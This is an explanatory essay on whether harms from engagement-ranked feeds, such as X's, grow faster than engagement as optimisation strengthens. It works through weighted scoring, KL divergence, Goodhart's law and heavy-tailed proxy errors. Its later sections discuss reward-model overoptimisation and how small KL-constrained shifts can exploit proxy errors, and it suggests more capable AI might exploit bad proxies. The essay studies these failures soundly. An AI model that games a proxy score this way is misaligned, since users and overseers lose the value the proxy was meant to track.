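# Do harms grow with optimisation strength in deployed recommender systems?

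## How engagement ranking works and what is claimed about it

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Amazon deployed the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the idea late, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For years, a typical feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. By 2016, Instagram's users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, and that year both Instagram and Twitter (now X) began ranking posts. TikTok relies on ranking so heavily that whom a user follows has little effect on what appears.

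Most large platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement, meaning any behaviour they can log, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or a minute of watching. Critics have long argued that this causes harm. A stronger claim is that the harm grows disproportionately as optimisation gets stronger, and that the same should be true of AI systems generally.

### One feed request

X is the easiest platform to examine because it publishes much of its code. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers candidates. According to X (2026), these are recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by accounts they don't follow. For the second group, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and a search retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao,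 2026) puts the pool at roughly 1,500 posts in the 2023 version, about half of them from followed accounts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked authors and posts containing muted words.

Next, a neural network of the type that also underlies chatbots takes in what the user has recently liked, answered and shared. For each candidate, it estimates the probability that the user will take each of a range of actions. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting and following the author, but also muting, blocking and reporting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X released that August, counts about sixty. Individual behaviour is hard to predict. According to Narayanan, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.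 The predictions are better at identifying what will appeal to many people or to a particular niche.

The software then combines the predictions into one number per post, using a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, and each w is the fixed weight for that action. In the August 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. The following example uses made-up probabilities to score three made-up posts on those three actions alone.

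| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jab at the other political party | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.0005 | 0.030 + 0.300 − 0.117 = 0.213 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.100 + 0.050 − 0.023 = 0.127 |
| A careful explanation of a tax change | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.0001 | 0.050 + 0.060 − 0.023 = 0.087 |

The jab ranks first although this user is less likely to like it than either of the others. Its lead comes from replies, and the sum has no term for whether a reply is friendly. If the probability of a report were one in a thousand instead of one in two thousand, the jab would score 0.096 and drop to second. The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so the weight of −234 does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some people have inferred. Reports are so rare that they would barely affect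 the score without a large weight.

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) write in *Choosing the Right Weights* that employees typically choose the weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. Platforms also revise them often, as Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. In the toy example, changing the reply weight to 1 makes the jab's score negative and puts it last. Real feeds may be less sensitive to the weights. X cut its reply weight from 13.5 to 5 between the 2023 and 2026 releases, but when Li and Gao applied the new published weights to their reconstruction of the older system, the order of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means no change).

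Because the formula adds its terms, any kind of engagement can stand in for any other at a fixed rate. With the August weights, an extra 0.10 of predicted liking raises a post's score exactly as much as an extra 0.01 of predicted replying. Li and Gao think this favours misinformation. They compared posts from the 2024 US election season that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sites, against 46% on posts linking to high-credibility sites. Low-credibility posts depend more on one-click reactions, which can make up for fewer replies when the terms are added. Li and Gao also simulated 2,083 sets of weights, and about three quarters of them widened the exposure gap in favour of low-credibility posts. This result describes how the formula behaves under assumptions about simulated users, not what X's real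 users saw.

After computing the sum, X's code shrinks the scores of repeat appearances by one author, so that a second post keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. It also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. The jab would still rank first, at 0.160, if it came from an account the user doesn't follow. The software then selects fifty posts, removes spam, gore and deleted material in a final check, and shows the user thirty-five.

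"Engagement ranking" in deployed products is therefore a mixture of engagement and other signals. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems at the University of California, Berkeley, told Justin Hendrix in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. In the same interview, Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, said that the engagement terms still dominate. Both claims can be true, because engagement can carry the most weight without being the only signal. Outsiders also see only part of the mixture. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that X's released code calls external services, such as the user database and the model server, that are not included in the release.

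### Why platforms use engagement, and why it is only a proxy

A platform company wants revenue and users who keep coming back for years, but neither goal helps much in ranking individual posts in a person's feed. Engagement does, because every post shown produces a response within seconds. By the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's calculation, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Surveys and star ratings produce a tiny fraction as much data.

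Engagement ranking also works commercially. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where staff from seven large platforms and academics shared their findings. Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to return. In Twitter's experiment, which began in 2016, users with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Stray infers that people who return to a product for years are probably getting something out of it. That seems fair, and it means engagement is evidence of what people value.

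But engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users want. Milli and colleagues model the predicted engagement with an item as the sum of four parts: how much the user would value the item on reflection; a bias peculiar to the behaviour, since people click on plenty of things they don't value; prediction error; and the effort the producer has put into provoking the behaviour, for instance with a misleading headline. Ranking by the total therefore rewards the other three parts as well as value to the user. Some behaviours are better guides to value than others. A like, for example, separates good items from bad ones more reliably than a click does. But the better guides can be harder to predict, so relying on them may make the ranking noisier.

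The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. It comes from a remark about monetary policy that the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. YouTube, for example, ranked videos before 2012 by how likely people were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails spread widely. It then moved to a target that included watch time, and reported fewer clicks in the short run but more returning users in the long run. In this form, the law is only a warning. It doesn't include the mathematics that determines how fast the measure and the goal diverge, or whether the goal ends up lower than where it started.

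### What counts as harm, and how researchers look for it

The research covers five main kinds of harm:

- unwanted or hostile content, meaning posts that users would rather not see, insults and harassment;
- misinformation, which researchers often count by the reputation of the site a post links to, because a fresh claim has no verdict yet;
- lower wellbeing, such as worse mood or less satisfaction with life;
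- compulsive use, where people scroll for longer than they meant to;
- political effects, including hostility between parties and pressure on politicians and publishers to write divisively.

Some of these claimed harms are easier to detect than others. Researchers can count hostile posts and misinformation in a feed, but changes in wellbeing and political attitudes are harder to trace to the feed because so much else in people's lives affects them. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking often shift what users say they have encountered. Broad measures such as wellbeing or polarisation typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is very small compared with the ordinary differences between people. They add that such null results cannot be read straightforwardly as proof that platforms have no effect. Narayanan worries that journalism or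 science may come to reward whatever spreads well on a feed, an effect that no survey of individual users would detect.

The main tool for separating cause from coincidence is the randomised experiment, which companies call an A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to two versions of the product and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. Tests for launching a feature usually last a week or two. In a longer test, called a holdout, the company keeps a random group of users on an older or simpler version, sometimes for years, while everyone else gets updates. The extra time can reverse a finding. In one long-running Facebook test, sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

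### The claim in four premises

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) makes a popular version of the claim, saying that the smarter the algorithm gets at reading a user's behaviour, "the further it drifts from what you actually care about". The study behind the article, by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared each person's "For You" feed with their feed of followed accounts. It found that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You". Going by the article's account, the study did not test whether making the algorithm smarter increases the drift.

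So the popular sentence bundles together claims that need separate evidence. Unpacked, and with the extension to AI added, there are four:

1. Engagement and what people value come apart.
2. Engagement ranking therefore makes some outcomes worse.
3. Those outcomes worsen faster than engagement rises, so that each further unit of engagement costs more harm than the last.
4. We should expect the same pattern in more capable AI systems.

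Each premise can hold while the next one fails. Premise 1 may hold without premise 2 if engagement is a poor guide to value but other parts of the ranking make up for it, or if the realistic alternative is no better. According to a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Twitter's chronological group saw a rate of "marginally abusive" posts about 8% higher than users of the ranked feed did. The ranked feed included terms for quality as well as engagement, so a platform can rank mostly by a flawed proxy and still show less abuse than a feed with no ranking.

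Premise 2 can be true without premise 3. Suppose every extra ten minutes of daily use exposes a user to one more hostile post. Someone might reasonably want to stop that harm, but it rises at a constant rate with engagement. An experiment that compares one ranked feed with one chronological feed cannot distinguish this case from one where harm accelerates, because two points fit both a straight line and any number of curves. Testing premise 3 takes at least three settings of the ranking and a scale for how strongly each one optimises.

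On premise 4, a recommender chooses among posts that people have already written, and staff can change its weights when something goes wrong. If its harms did accelerate, the cause might be producers learning to game the formula, or users provoking one another. A more capable system working on a different task might have neither problem, or might start with a better proxy, but it might also be able to exploit a bad proxy far more.

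## What optimisation strength means for a recommender system

To find out whether harm accelerates as optimisation gets stronger, researchers need to measure optimisation strength. Optimisation strength is how far a system moves the selection of items towards a high proxy score, compared with a stated baseline. For a recommender, the proxy score is a weighted sum of the engagement that posts receive, with the weights held fixed. The baseline could be a random draw from the same posts, a chronological feed or last year's ranking, and the measured strength depends on which is used. After a minor update to its ranking, X's feed is weakly optimised compared with last month's version but very strongly optimised compared with a random draw from everything posted that day.

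The definition refers to users' actual engagement because ranking posts by useless predictions, however strictly, does not move the selection towards anything in particular.

### What makes it stronger

One way to get more engagement is to choose from more posts for each place in the feed. Meta (2023) described how Instagram does this for Explore, its page of suggested posts. Several retrieval programs pull hundreds of items from a pool of billions, and later stages cut thousands of candidates down to hundreds. Meta wrote that it could rank everything if it had unlimited computing power. Building a feed takes a lot of computing power. According to Twitter, each feed took 220 seconds of processor time in 2023, spread across many processors so that users waited about 1.5 seconds. Twitter built roughly five billion feeds a day.

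A platform can also predict engagement more accurately, and most of the recent investment seems to have gone into this. Twitter's main ranking model in 2023 had about 48 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns from data. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced ten times as many parameters in one part of the recommendation system and three times the training compute, according to the list of posts in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. By 2026 X had replaced all its hand-designed inputs with a neural network adapted from Grok-1, the company's language model. Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that Meta was also working on merging language models with the systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

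These figures measure the size of the models, not gains in engagement. A model with ten times as many parameters optimises more strongly only to the extent that it predicts better. The data may also matter more than the model. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute about Twitter's code, Narayanan points out that two algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

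A platform can give engagement more weight against its other goals without changing the candidates or the predictions. X's code has a setting that does almost exactly this. After scoring, the software takes roughly the top 150 posts and picks a set that balances high scores against variety. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that a number between 0 and 1, currently 0.65, controls this balance. Raising it towards 1 would make the selection depend more on scores and less on variety.

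Speed of learning varies a good deal, even within one product. In 2023 Twitter trained its main ranking model continuously on new interactions, but updated its map of users' communities every three weeks and had gone several years without retraining the simpler model that shortlisted posts from followed accounts. X's newer model takes the user's recent actions as an input, so a few likes can change the feed within minutes without retraining. Faster learning works mainly by making predictions more accurate, so it overlaps with the investment in larger models.

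The last possibility, a longer planning horizon, is mostly a research topic. X's formula scores a post by the responses it is likely to get now. A system that planned further ahead would choose posts for their effect on engagement over weeks, including any effect from changing the user's habits or tastes. The usual method would be reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe this method as largely experimental for recommenders and not yet widely deployed, and say that sparse data and delayed feedback make long-term goals hard to optimise in practice.

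The nearest deployed equivalent is probably a team using a year-long holdout to choose between two versions of a product. This planning can make a product less pushy. In Facebook's notification test, for instance, sending more notifications did better in the first weeks, but sending fewer did better after a year.

### Measuring strength in bits

Researchers who study language models have a ready-made scale for this. Suppose a language model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, then tells us how different the selected answers are from the model's ordinary ones. For this procedure it has an exact formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

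KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation is short. Give every possible answer a percentile u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so its probability density is 1 throughout. The best of n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score below it. KL divergence is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

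average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

For the best of n, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula. The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits, which are easier to picture. Choosing at random from the better half of the answers, instead of from all of them, is a shift of 1 bit, and choosing at random from the best quarter is a shift of 2 bits.

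The same arithmetic works for posts. Picking the best of 10 moves the selection by 1.4 nats, or 2.0 bits. Picking the best of 1,500, the number of candidates Twitter reported in 2023, moves it by 6.3 nats, or 9.1 bits. The number has since risen to about 1,700 in the code X released in September 2025, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X*, which makes 9.3 bits. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives "a few thousand" for August 2026. With 3,000 candidates, the figure would be 10.1 bits. Once the number of candidates is large, each doubling adds only about one bit. The most extreme selection Gao and colleagues tried was the best of 60,000 answers, or about 14 bits.

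The figure of 9.1 bits measures only how strongly X selects the top post from 1,500 candidates, not the strength of the whole feed. For a post drawn at random from the top 35, which make up a feed, the figure is only about 5.2 bits. Earlier stages had also already chosen the 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts. If Twitter had instead ranked all of the roughly 500 million posts written each day in one step, the figure for the top slot would have been about 27 bits.

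The chronological feed, the baseline in most experiments, causes a worse problem. Ranked feeds include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The chronological feed gives those posts zero probability, so the KL divergence of the ranked feed from it is infinite. Researchers therefore can't use KL divergence for the comparison they make most often, at least unless they restrict both feeds to posts from followed accounts.

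### Why the engagement gain is usually a better scale

The formula for the best of n depends only on the number of candidates, not on the quality of the predictions. Choosing the top item from 1,500 ranked by random numbers would also score 9.1 bits.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the candidates' predicted scores and the engagement they would really get each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r between the two. The top-scoring of n candidates is then expected to get more engagement than the average candidate, by r times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. That maximum is about 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws, 3.36 for 1,500 and 3.54 for 3,000. The last three columns of the table show the resulting difference in engagement, in standard deviations.

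| Candidates | KL (bits) | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 1,500 | 9.1 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 3,000 | 10.1 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.77 |

Doubling the candidates from 1,500 to 3,000 adds one bit but hardly any engagement, while doubling the correlation doubles the gain without adding any bits. A system that chose from 10 posts with a correlation of 0.6 would get more engagement (0.92) than one that chose from 1,500 with a correlation of 0.25. These figures assume bell curves, and extra candidates would add more engagement if a few posts were far more engaging than the rest. But the table suggests that a platform with over a thousand candidates has more to gain from better predictions than from a longer list, which fits where X and Meta have been spending.

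Gao and colleagues found a related problem in language models when they compared picking the best of n answers with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence for a similar improvement, and they concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare different methods of optimisation. Some changes to a model are unrelated to the score and raise the divergence without improving anything, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. They suggested the proxy score as another possible measure, and the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against it.

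For a recommender, the corresponding measure of optimisation strength is the engagement gain over the baseline. A company can measure this gain with an ordinary A/B test, including when the baseline is a chronological feed. The gain rises with better predictions as well as with more candidates. We also need this measure to test whether harm rises faster than engagement.

When calculating the gain, both groups' engagement has to be added up with the same weights, or the comparison means little. The gain should also be measured per post shown. Total engagement can rise because people see more posts, which a platform can cause with notifications or autoplay without changing the ranking.

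### Strength, exposure and the choice of target

If two people have identically ranked feeds and one scrolls for twice as long, that person has twice the exposure, but the optimisation behind the feed is no stronger. It may be weaker per post. X's software stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and can reuse them when the user refreshes, so a person who keeps scrolling moves further down the same list. Drawing a post from the top 70 of 1,500 candidates involves about one bit less selection than drawing it from the top 35. Over a longer period, heavy use could strengthen optimisation by giving the model more data to learn from.

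A study's result can reverse depending on whether harm is measured per post or per day. Twitter's chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than the ranked group, and its rate of abusive posts was about 8% higher. But if both figures are averages for the same users, the chronological group saw only about two thirds as many abusive posts a day (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67).

Harm can reasonably be counted per day or per post. A regulator who wants to know what ranking does to people should count harm per day, which includes the effect of extra time spent on the platform, because ranking is part of the reason people spend it. A researcher who wants to know whether stronger selection picks worse posts should count harm per post, which leaves that effect out. A rise in harm per day doesn't show that harm per post has risen, because people may be seeing more posts.

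A larger model with unchanged weights is a cleaner case of increased strength, although it can change a feed more than one might expect. Suppose an older model couldn't tell which of the three posts scored earlier would draw replies, and gave the jab, the holiday photo and the tax explanation the same average probability. The reply term would then add the same amount to each score and have no effect on the order. The photo would come first at 0.213, the explanation second at 0.163 and the jab last at 0.050. A model that gets the reply probabilities right puts the jab first, because replies now largely determine the order.

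If the new model had instead become better at predicting reports, it might have pushed the jab down. Milli and colleagues prove that, in a model where two items compete for a user's attention, less noisy predictions always make it more likely that the item the user values more will come first, whatever the weights. This result assumes that people are more likely to engage with the better item in each of the ways the formula counts. Where the worse item attracts more engagement overall, the same mathematics implies that better predictions put it first more reliably. Accuracy strengthens whatever relation already holds between engagement and value, so we need to know that relation to tell whether a larger model is good or bad for users.

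Suppose that a platform trains its model to predict whether people will say a post was worth their time, ranks posts by that prediction, and gets steadily better at it. The optimisation is getting stronger as measured by the survey answers, but may be getting weaker as measured by clicks and watch time. I don't see a way to define strength that avoids this, so "stronger optimisation is worse" can't be true of every target. Milli and colleagues offer some evidence that the choice of target matters. Using data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, they worked out the weights that would serve users best under their model, and found that those weights would also reduce misinformation, which they had not set out to do.

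Weights are the hardest case. Doubling all of them leaves the order of the posts unchanged. Only their relative sizes matter, so almost any change to a single weight alters what the system optimises for. X, for example, adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when the user and the author of an original post follow each other. If the friend who posted the holiday photo qualifies, the photo's score rises from 0.127 to 0.277 and it overtakes the jab, at 0.213. Whether this is stronger optimisation for engagement depends on which formula is used to judge it. The top post's score rises from 0.213 to 0.277 under the new formula but falls from 0.213 to 0.127 under the old one. In this example, giving more weight to one kind of engagement also makes the feed friendlier.

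It can be unclear whether a real change moves a recommender towards or away from optimising for engagement. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian article on X's August code, gives a weight of −43.2 for the prediction that a user will tap "not interested". By December it was −55.72, according to Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on a later release. On its own, the larger penalty would suggest a move away from engagement and towards what users say they want, but the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. As a result, the penalty fell from 86 to 79 times the weight on a like, while rising by 29% relative to the weight on sharing a post by copying its link, which stayed at 20.

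Most of the evidence from inside companies doesn't separate the effect of optimisation strength from the effects of other changes. When Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, it changed both what it rewarded and how strongly it optimised, and either could have caused a bad result. Switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one changes the target, the optimisation strength and the exposure at once.

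An experiment could separate the effects of optimisation strength from those of the target. X could give different groups of users different values of its variety setting, say 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95, and leave the engagement formula alone. Comparing harm per post with engagement per post across the four groups would show the effect of strength with the target held fixed. To study the target, X could randomly vary the weights in the formula. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X*, the 2025 code includes an option that randomly adjusts the weights for each user each day. The option is off by default, and outsiders can't tell from the code whether X has ever used it.

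## What it would mean for harm to grow disproportionately

Suppose a platform runs its ranking system at several optimisation strengths and measures harm at each one. "Disproportionate" could describe any of three patterns in the results.

Average harm might bend upward as engagement rises, which is premise 3.

Severe cases might become much more common while average harm rises steadily. For example, the typical post in a feed could get slightly ruder at a constant rate while the number of death threats goes up fivefold.

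Harm might also be concentrated in a few users. If a change adds an average of one hostile post per user per day, every user could see one more, or one user in twenty could see twenty more and the rest none. Because this pattern is a difference between users, it can occur at a single ranking strength, even if harm doesn't accelerate as ranking gets stronger. Researchers need results for individual users to detect it.

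Whether harm grows disproportionately also depends on the unit of harm. Software that rates hostility from 0 to 1 can rank posts, but its ratings don't measure how much damage they do. If a post rated 0.9 does ten times as much damage as one rated 0.6, the average rating could rise at a constant rate while average damage accelerates.

### The simplest model

The bell-curve model from the previous section needs only one addition to cover harm. Let each candidate post have a ranking score and a level of harm, both normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the two have a correlation of 0.2. Then:

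expected harm = 0.2 × score

The top-scoring post out of 10, 100 or 1,000 posts has an expected score of 1.54, 2.51 or 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If harm has a correlation of 0.2 with the score, the expected extra harm is 0.31, 0.50 or 0.65 standard deviations. If engagement has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, the expected engagement gain is half the expected score. Harm per unit of engagement is therefore 0.4 however many posts the system chooses from.

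Now count only severe posts, meaning those more than 3 standard deviations up the harm scale. In a random draw, 0.14% of posts are that harmful. To get the share among selected posts, fix the score at its expected value, s. Harm is then normal with a mean of 0.2s and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²) = 0.98, and the share is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

(3 − 0.2s) / 0.98

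For the best of 100 posts, this is (3 − 0.50) / 0.98 = 2.55, which a normal variable exceeds 0.54% of the time.

| Posts to choose from | KL (bits) | Engagement gain | Average extra harm | Severe posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.30% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.54% |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 1.62 | 0.65 | 0.82% |

The share of severe posts rises from one in 740 to about one in 120. Between successive rows, each unit of engagement adds about 0.2, then 0.5, then 0.8 percentage points of severe posts, so this curve bends upward. (Fixing the score slightly understates the shares. Letting it vary gives 0.32%, 0.55% and 0.83%.) The increase is larger for worse content, with the share of posts beyond 4 standard deviations growing about tenfold, compared with sixfold for those beyond 3.

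The proxy has not failed in this example. The tail of a bell curve is so thin that a small shift of the whole curve pushes many times more posts past a distant threshold. We should therefore expect severe cases to rise at an increasing rate even under an ordinary, mildly harmful ranking, and this isn't evidence that average harm is accelerating.

The choice of horizontal axis also affects how harm appears to grow. Average harm flattens when plotted against KL divergence, because the first 2 bits add 0.31 and the last 3.3 bits add only 0.15. The expected maximum of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n), a standard result that *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses in its proofs. The severe share is close to a straight line against KL divergence. The same results can therefore appear to level off, rise steadily or accelerate, depending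 on what the researcher plots.

If harm is related to the score only through engagement, better predictions don't change the ratio of harm to engagement. In that case the numbers above imply a correlation of 0.4 between harm and engagement. Raising the score's correlation with engagement from 0.5 to 0.75 raises its correlation with harm from 0.2 to 0.3, so the ratio stays at 0.4.

The ratio stays constant whenever expected harm and expected engagement both rise in a straight line with the score, whether or not the scores follow a bell curve. Average harm can accelerate only if at least one of those relationships is curved.

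### The forms of Goodhart's law

Most of the relevant theory is about a goal, such as value to the user, rather than harm. We can treat the goal as benefits minus harms. If both are proportional to engagement, the goal either rises indefinitely or falls from the start. For the goal to rise and then fall, as it does in overoptimisation, benefits or harms must grow nonlinearly. Benefits alone could do so, if people get most of what they want from a feed early on while harm keeps rising at the same rate. A peak in users' overall satisfaction therefore wouldn't prove premise 3.

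*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting on a measure can break its relation to a goal.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus noise. The highest-scoring items tend to have both a high true value and a positive error, so their true value falls short of their score. Choosing basketball players by height alone has this effect. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra unit of score still improves the goal by a fixed amount on average, equal to Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)). When the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real. Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable for any imperfect measure, but in this simple case the shortfall grows only in proportion to the score.

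In the extremal form, selection reaches items unlike those on which the relation was learned. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen: a simplified model may fit ordinary cases but miss terms that matter only at the extremes, or the relation itself may change past some point. They illustrate the second with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle. On a social media platform, a moderate chance of a reply might mean that a post is interesting, while a very high chance might mean that it starts fights. Average harm would then rise more steeply once posts that start fights dominated the top of the ranking. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, points out that the extremal form is harder to anticipate than the regressional form because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

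The causal form comes from intervening on the measure. A teacher who alters grades breaks their link to learning, and a platform that puts the reply button where people tap it by accident gets more replies of less value. In the adversarial form, other people respond to the measure for their own ends, as when publishers learn what a ranking formula rewards. Harm could then keep growing while the formula stays the same, so a graph of harm against optimisation strength might not show it.

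### Heavy tails

How often large errors occur matters a great deal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They study how the average value of G among top-scoring items changes as selection gets stricter. In all but one of their theorems, the error is independent of the goal.

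If the goal and the error are both normal, the goal keeps rising. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the goal rises and then levels off. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the goal rises and then falls sharply towards the average of unselected items. When enormous errors are common enough, an extreme score nearly always results from one and carries little information about the goal.

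A heavy-tailed error does less damage if the goal is heavy-tailed too. If the goal's tail is the heavier of the two, stricter selection makes the measure more reliable. The measure eventually fails if the error's tail is heavier, but this can happen only under very strict selection. In one example, the error's standard deviation was only 1/256 of the goal's, and the goal began to decline at a selection of about one item in four million, or 22 bits. That is between the 9 bits needed to pick Twitter's top post from its candidates and the 27 bits needed to pick it from a whole day's posts. With larger errors, the decline would begin at weaker selection.

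El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for a bounded goal with power-law errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Engagement surely correlates with value much less closely than either figure. If feeds met these assumptions, stronger optimisation would have started to reduce their value long ago.

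Even so, the top-ranked posts would be no worse on average than a random draw. A better post needs less error in its favour to reach a given score, so when errors are independent of the goal, selecting high scores cannot lower the average value of the goal, however heavy the tail of the errors is. Ranking can leave users worse off than no ranking only if the errors depend on the goal, with bad posts attracting more undeserved engagement than good ones.

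That dependence is plausible for a recommender, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of it. When the goal and the error are jointly normal, the average goal among items scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(M)

The goal rises with m whenever the goal varies more than the error, whatever the correlation between them. If the error varies more and has a strong enough negative correlation with the goal, the multiplier is negative. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit of m. Premise 2 then holds without premise 3, because the ranking does harm from the start but at a constant rate.

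In the other case, the goal has an exponential distribution, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Stricter selection drives the goal toward zero, its minimum. Unexpectedly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the goal to a quarter for one tail and to an eighth for a lighter one. So a heavy tail doesn't by itself determine how bad the outcome is.

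Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which items within one standard deviation of average quality have large, normally distributed errors and all other items have none. Under strong selection, the top scores go to mediocre items with large positive errors, so the quality of the selected items is never more than one standard deviation above average.

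Kwa and colleagues' main result is about KL divergence, which measures how far a system has moved from its original behaviour. Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far, hoping that a small move can't do much damage. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small move can do a lot of damage when the score has heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, for any x above 1, so that the average error is 1.5. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion items. A system that shows such items once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, doubles the average error with a KL divergence of only 0.02 bits. Picking the best of 10 items produces a divergence a hundred times as large. The score rises sharply, but users gain nothing. The theorem shows that such systems exist, though Kwa and colleagues think that training would more often produce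 a different system.

They also note that this failure can't happen when the score is bounded. X's formula is bounded because probabilities can't exceed 1, but minutes watched have no such tight limit. Even a bounded score can behave much like a heavy-tailed one if its limit is far above typical values. In the toy example from the first section, the best post scored 0.213, while the highest possible score on those three actions was 5.5.

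Researchers can check whether real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for extreme ones found little. For a recommender, the error is the gap between a post's score and its value to the user. To test whether this error is heavy-tailed, researchers would need survey ratings of many posts, including those with the very highest scores, and not just engagement data.

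Feedback is one way large errors might arise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm with a test that made the user's original taste ten times as persistent as it really was. The test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true results, but the version with the highest test score scored only 986 on the true measure, while the best version scored 56,539. They don't regard such a simple simulation as strong evidence about real platforms, but it does show that a proxy can track the true measure well on average and still be terrible at identifying the best version.

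### Goals that the formula leaves out

Harm can also accelerate without any noise, if the formula omits something that competes with engagement for a limited resource. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety of content and community wellbeing. The formula includes only the first two. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four quantities to add up to no more than 100.

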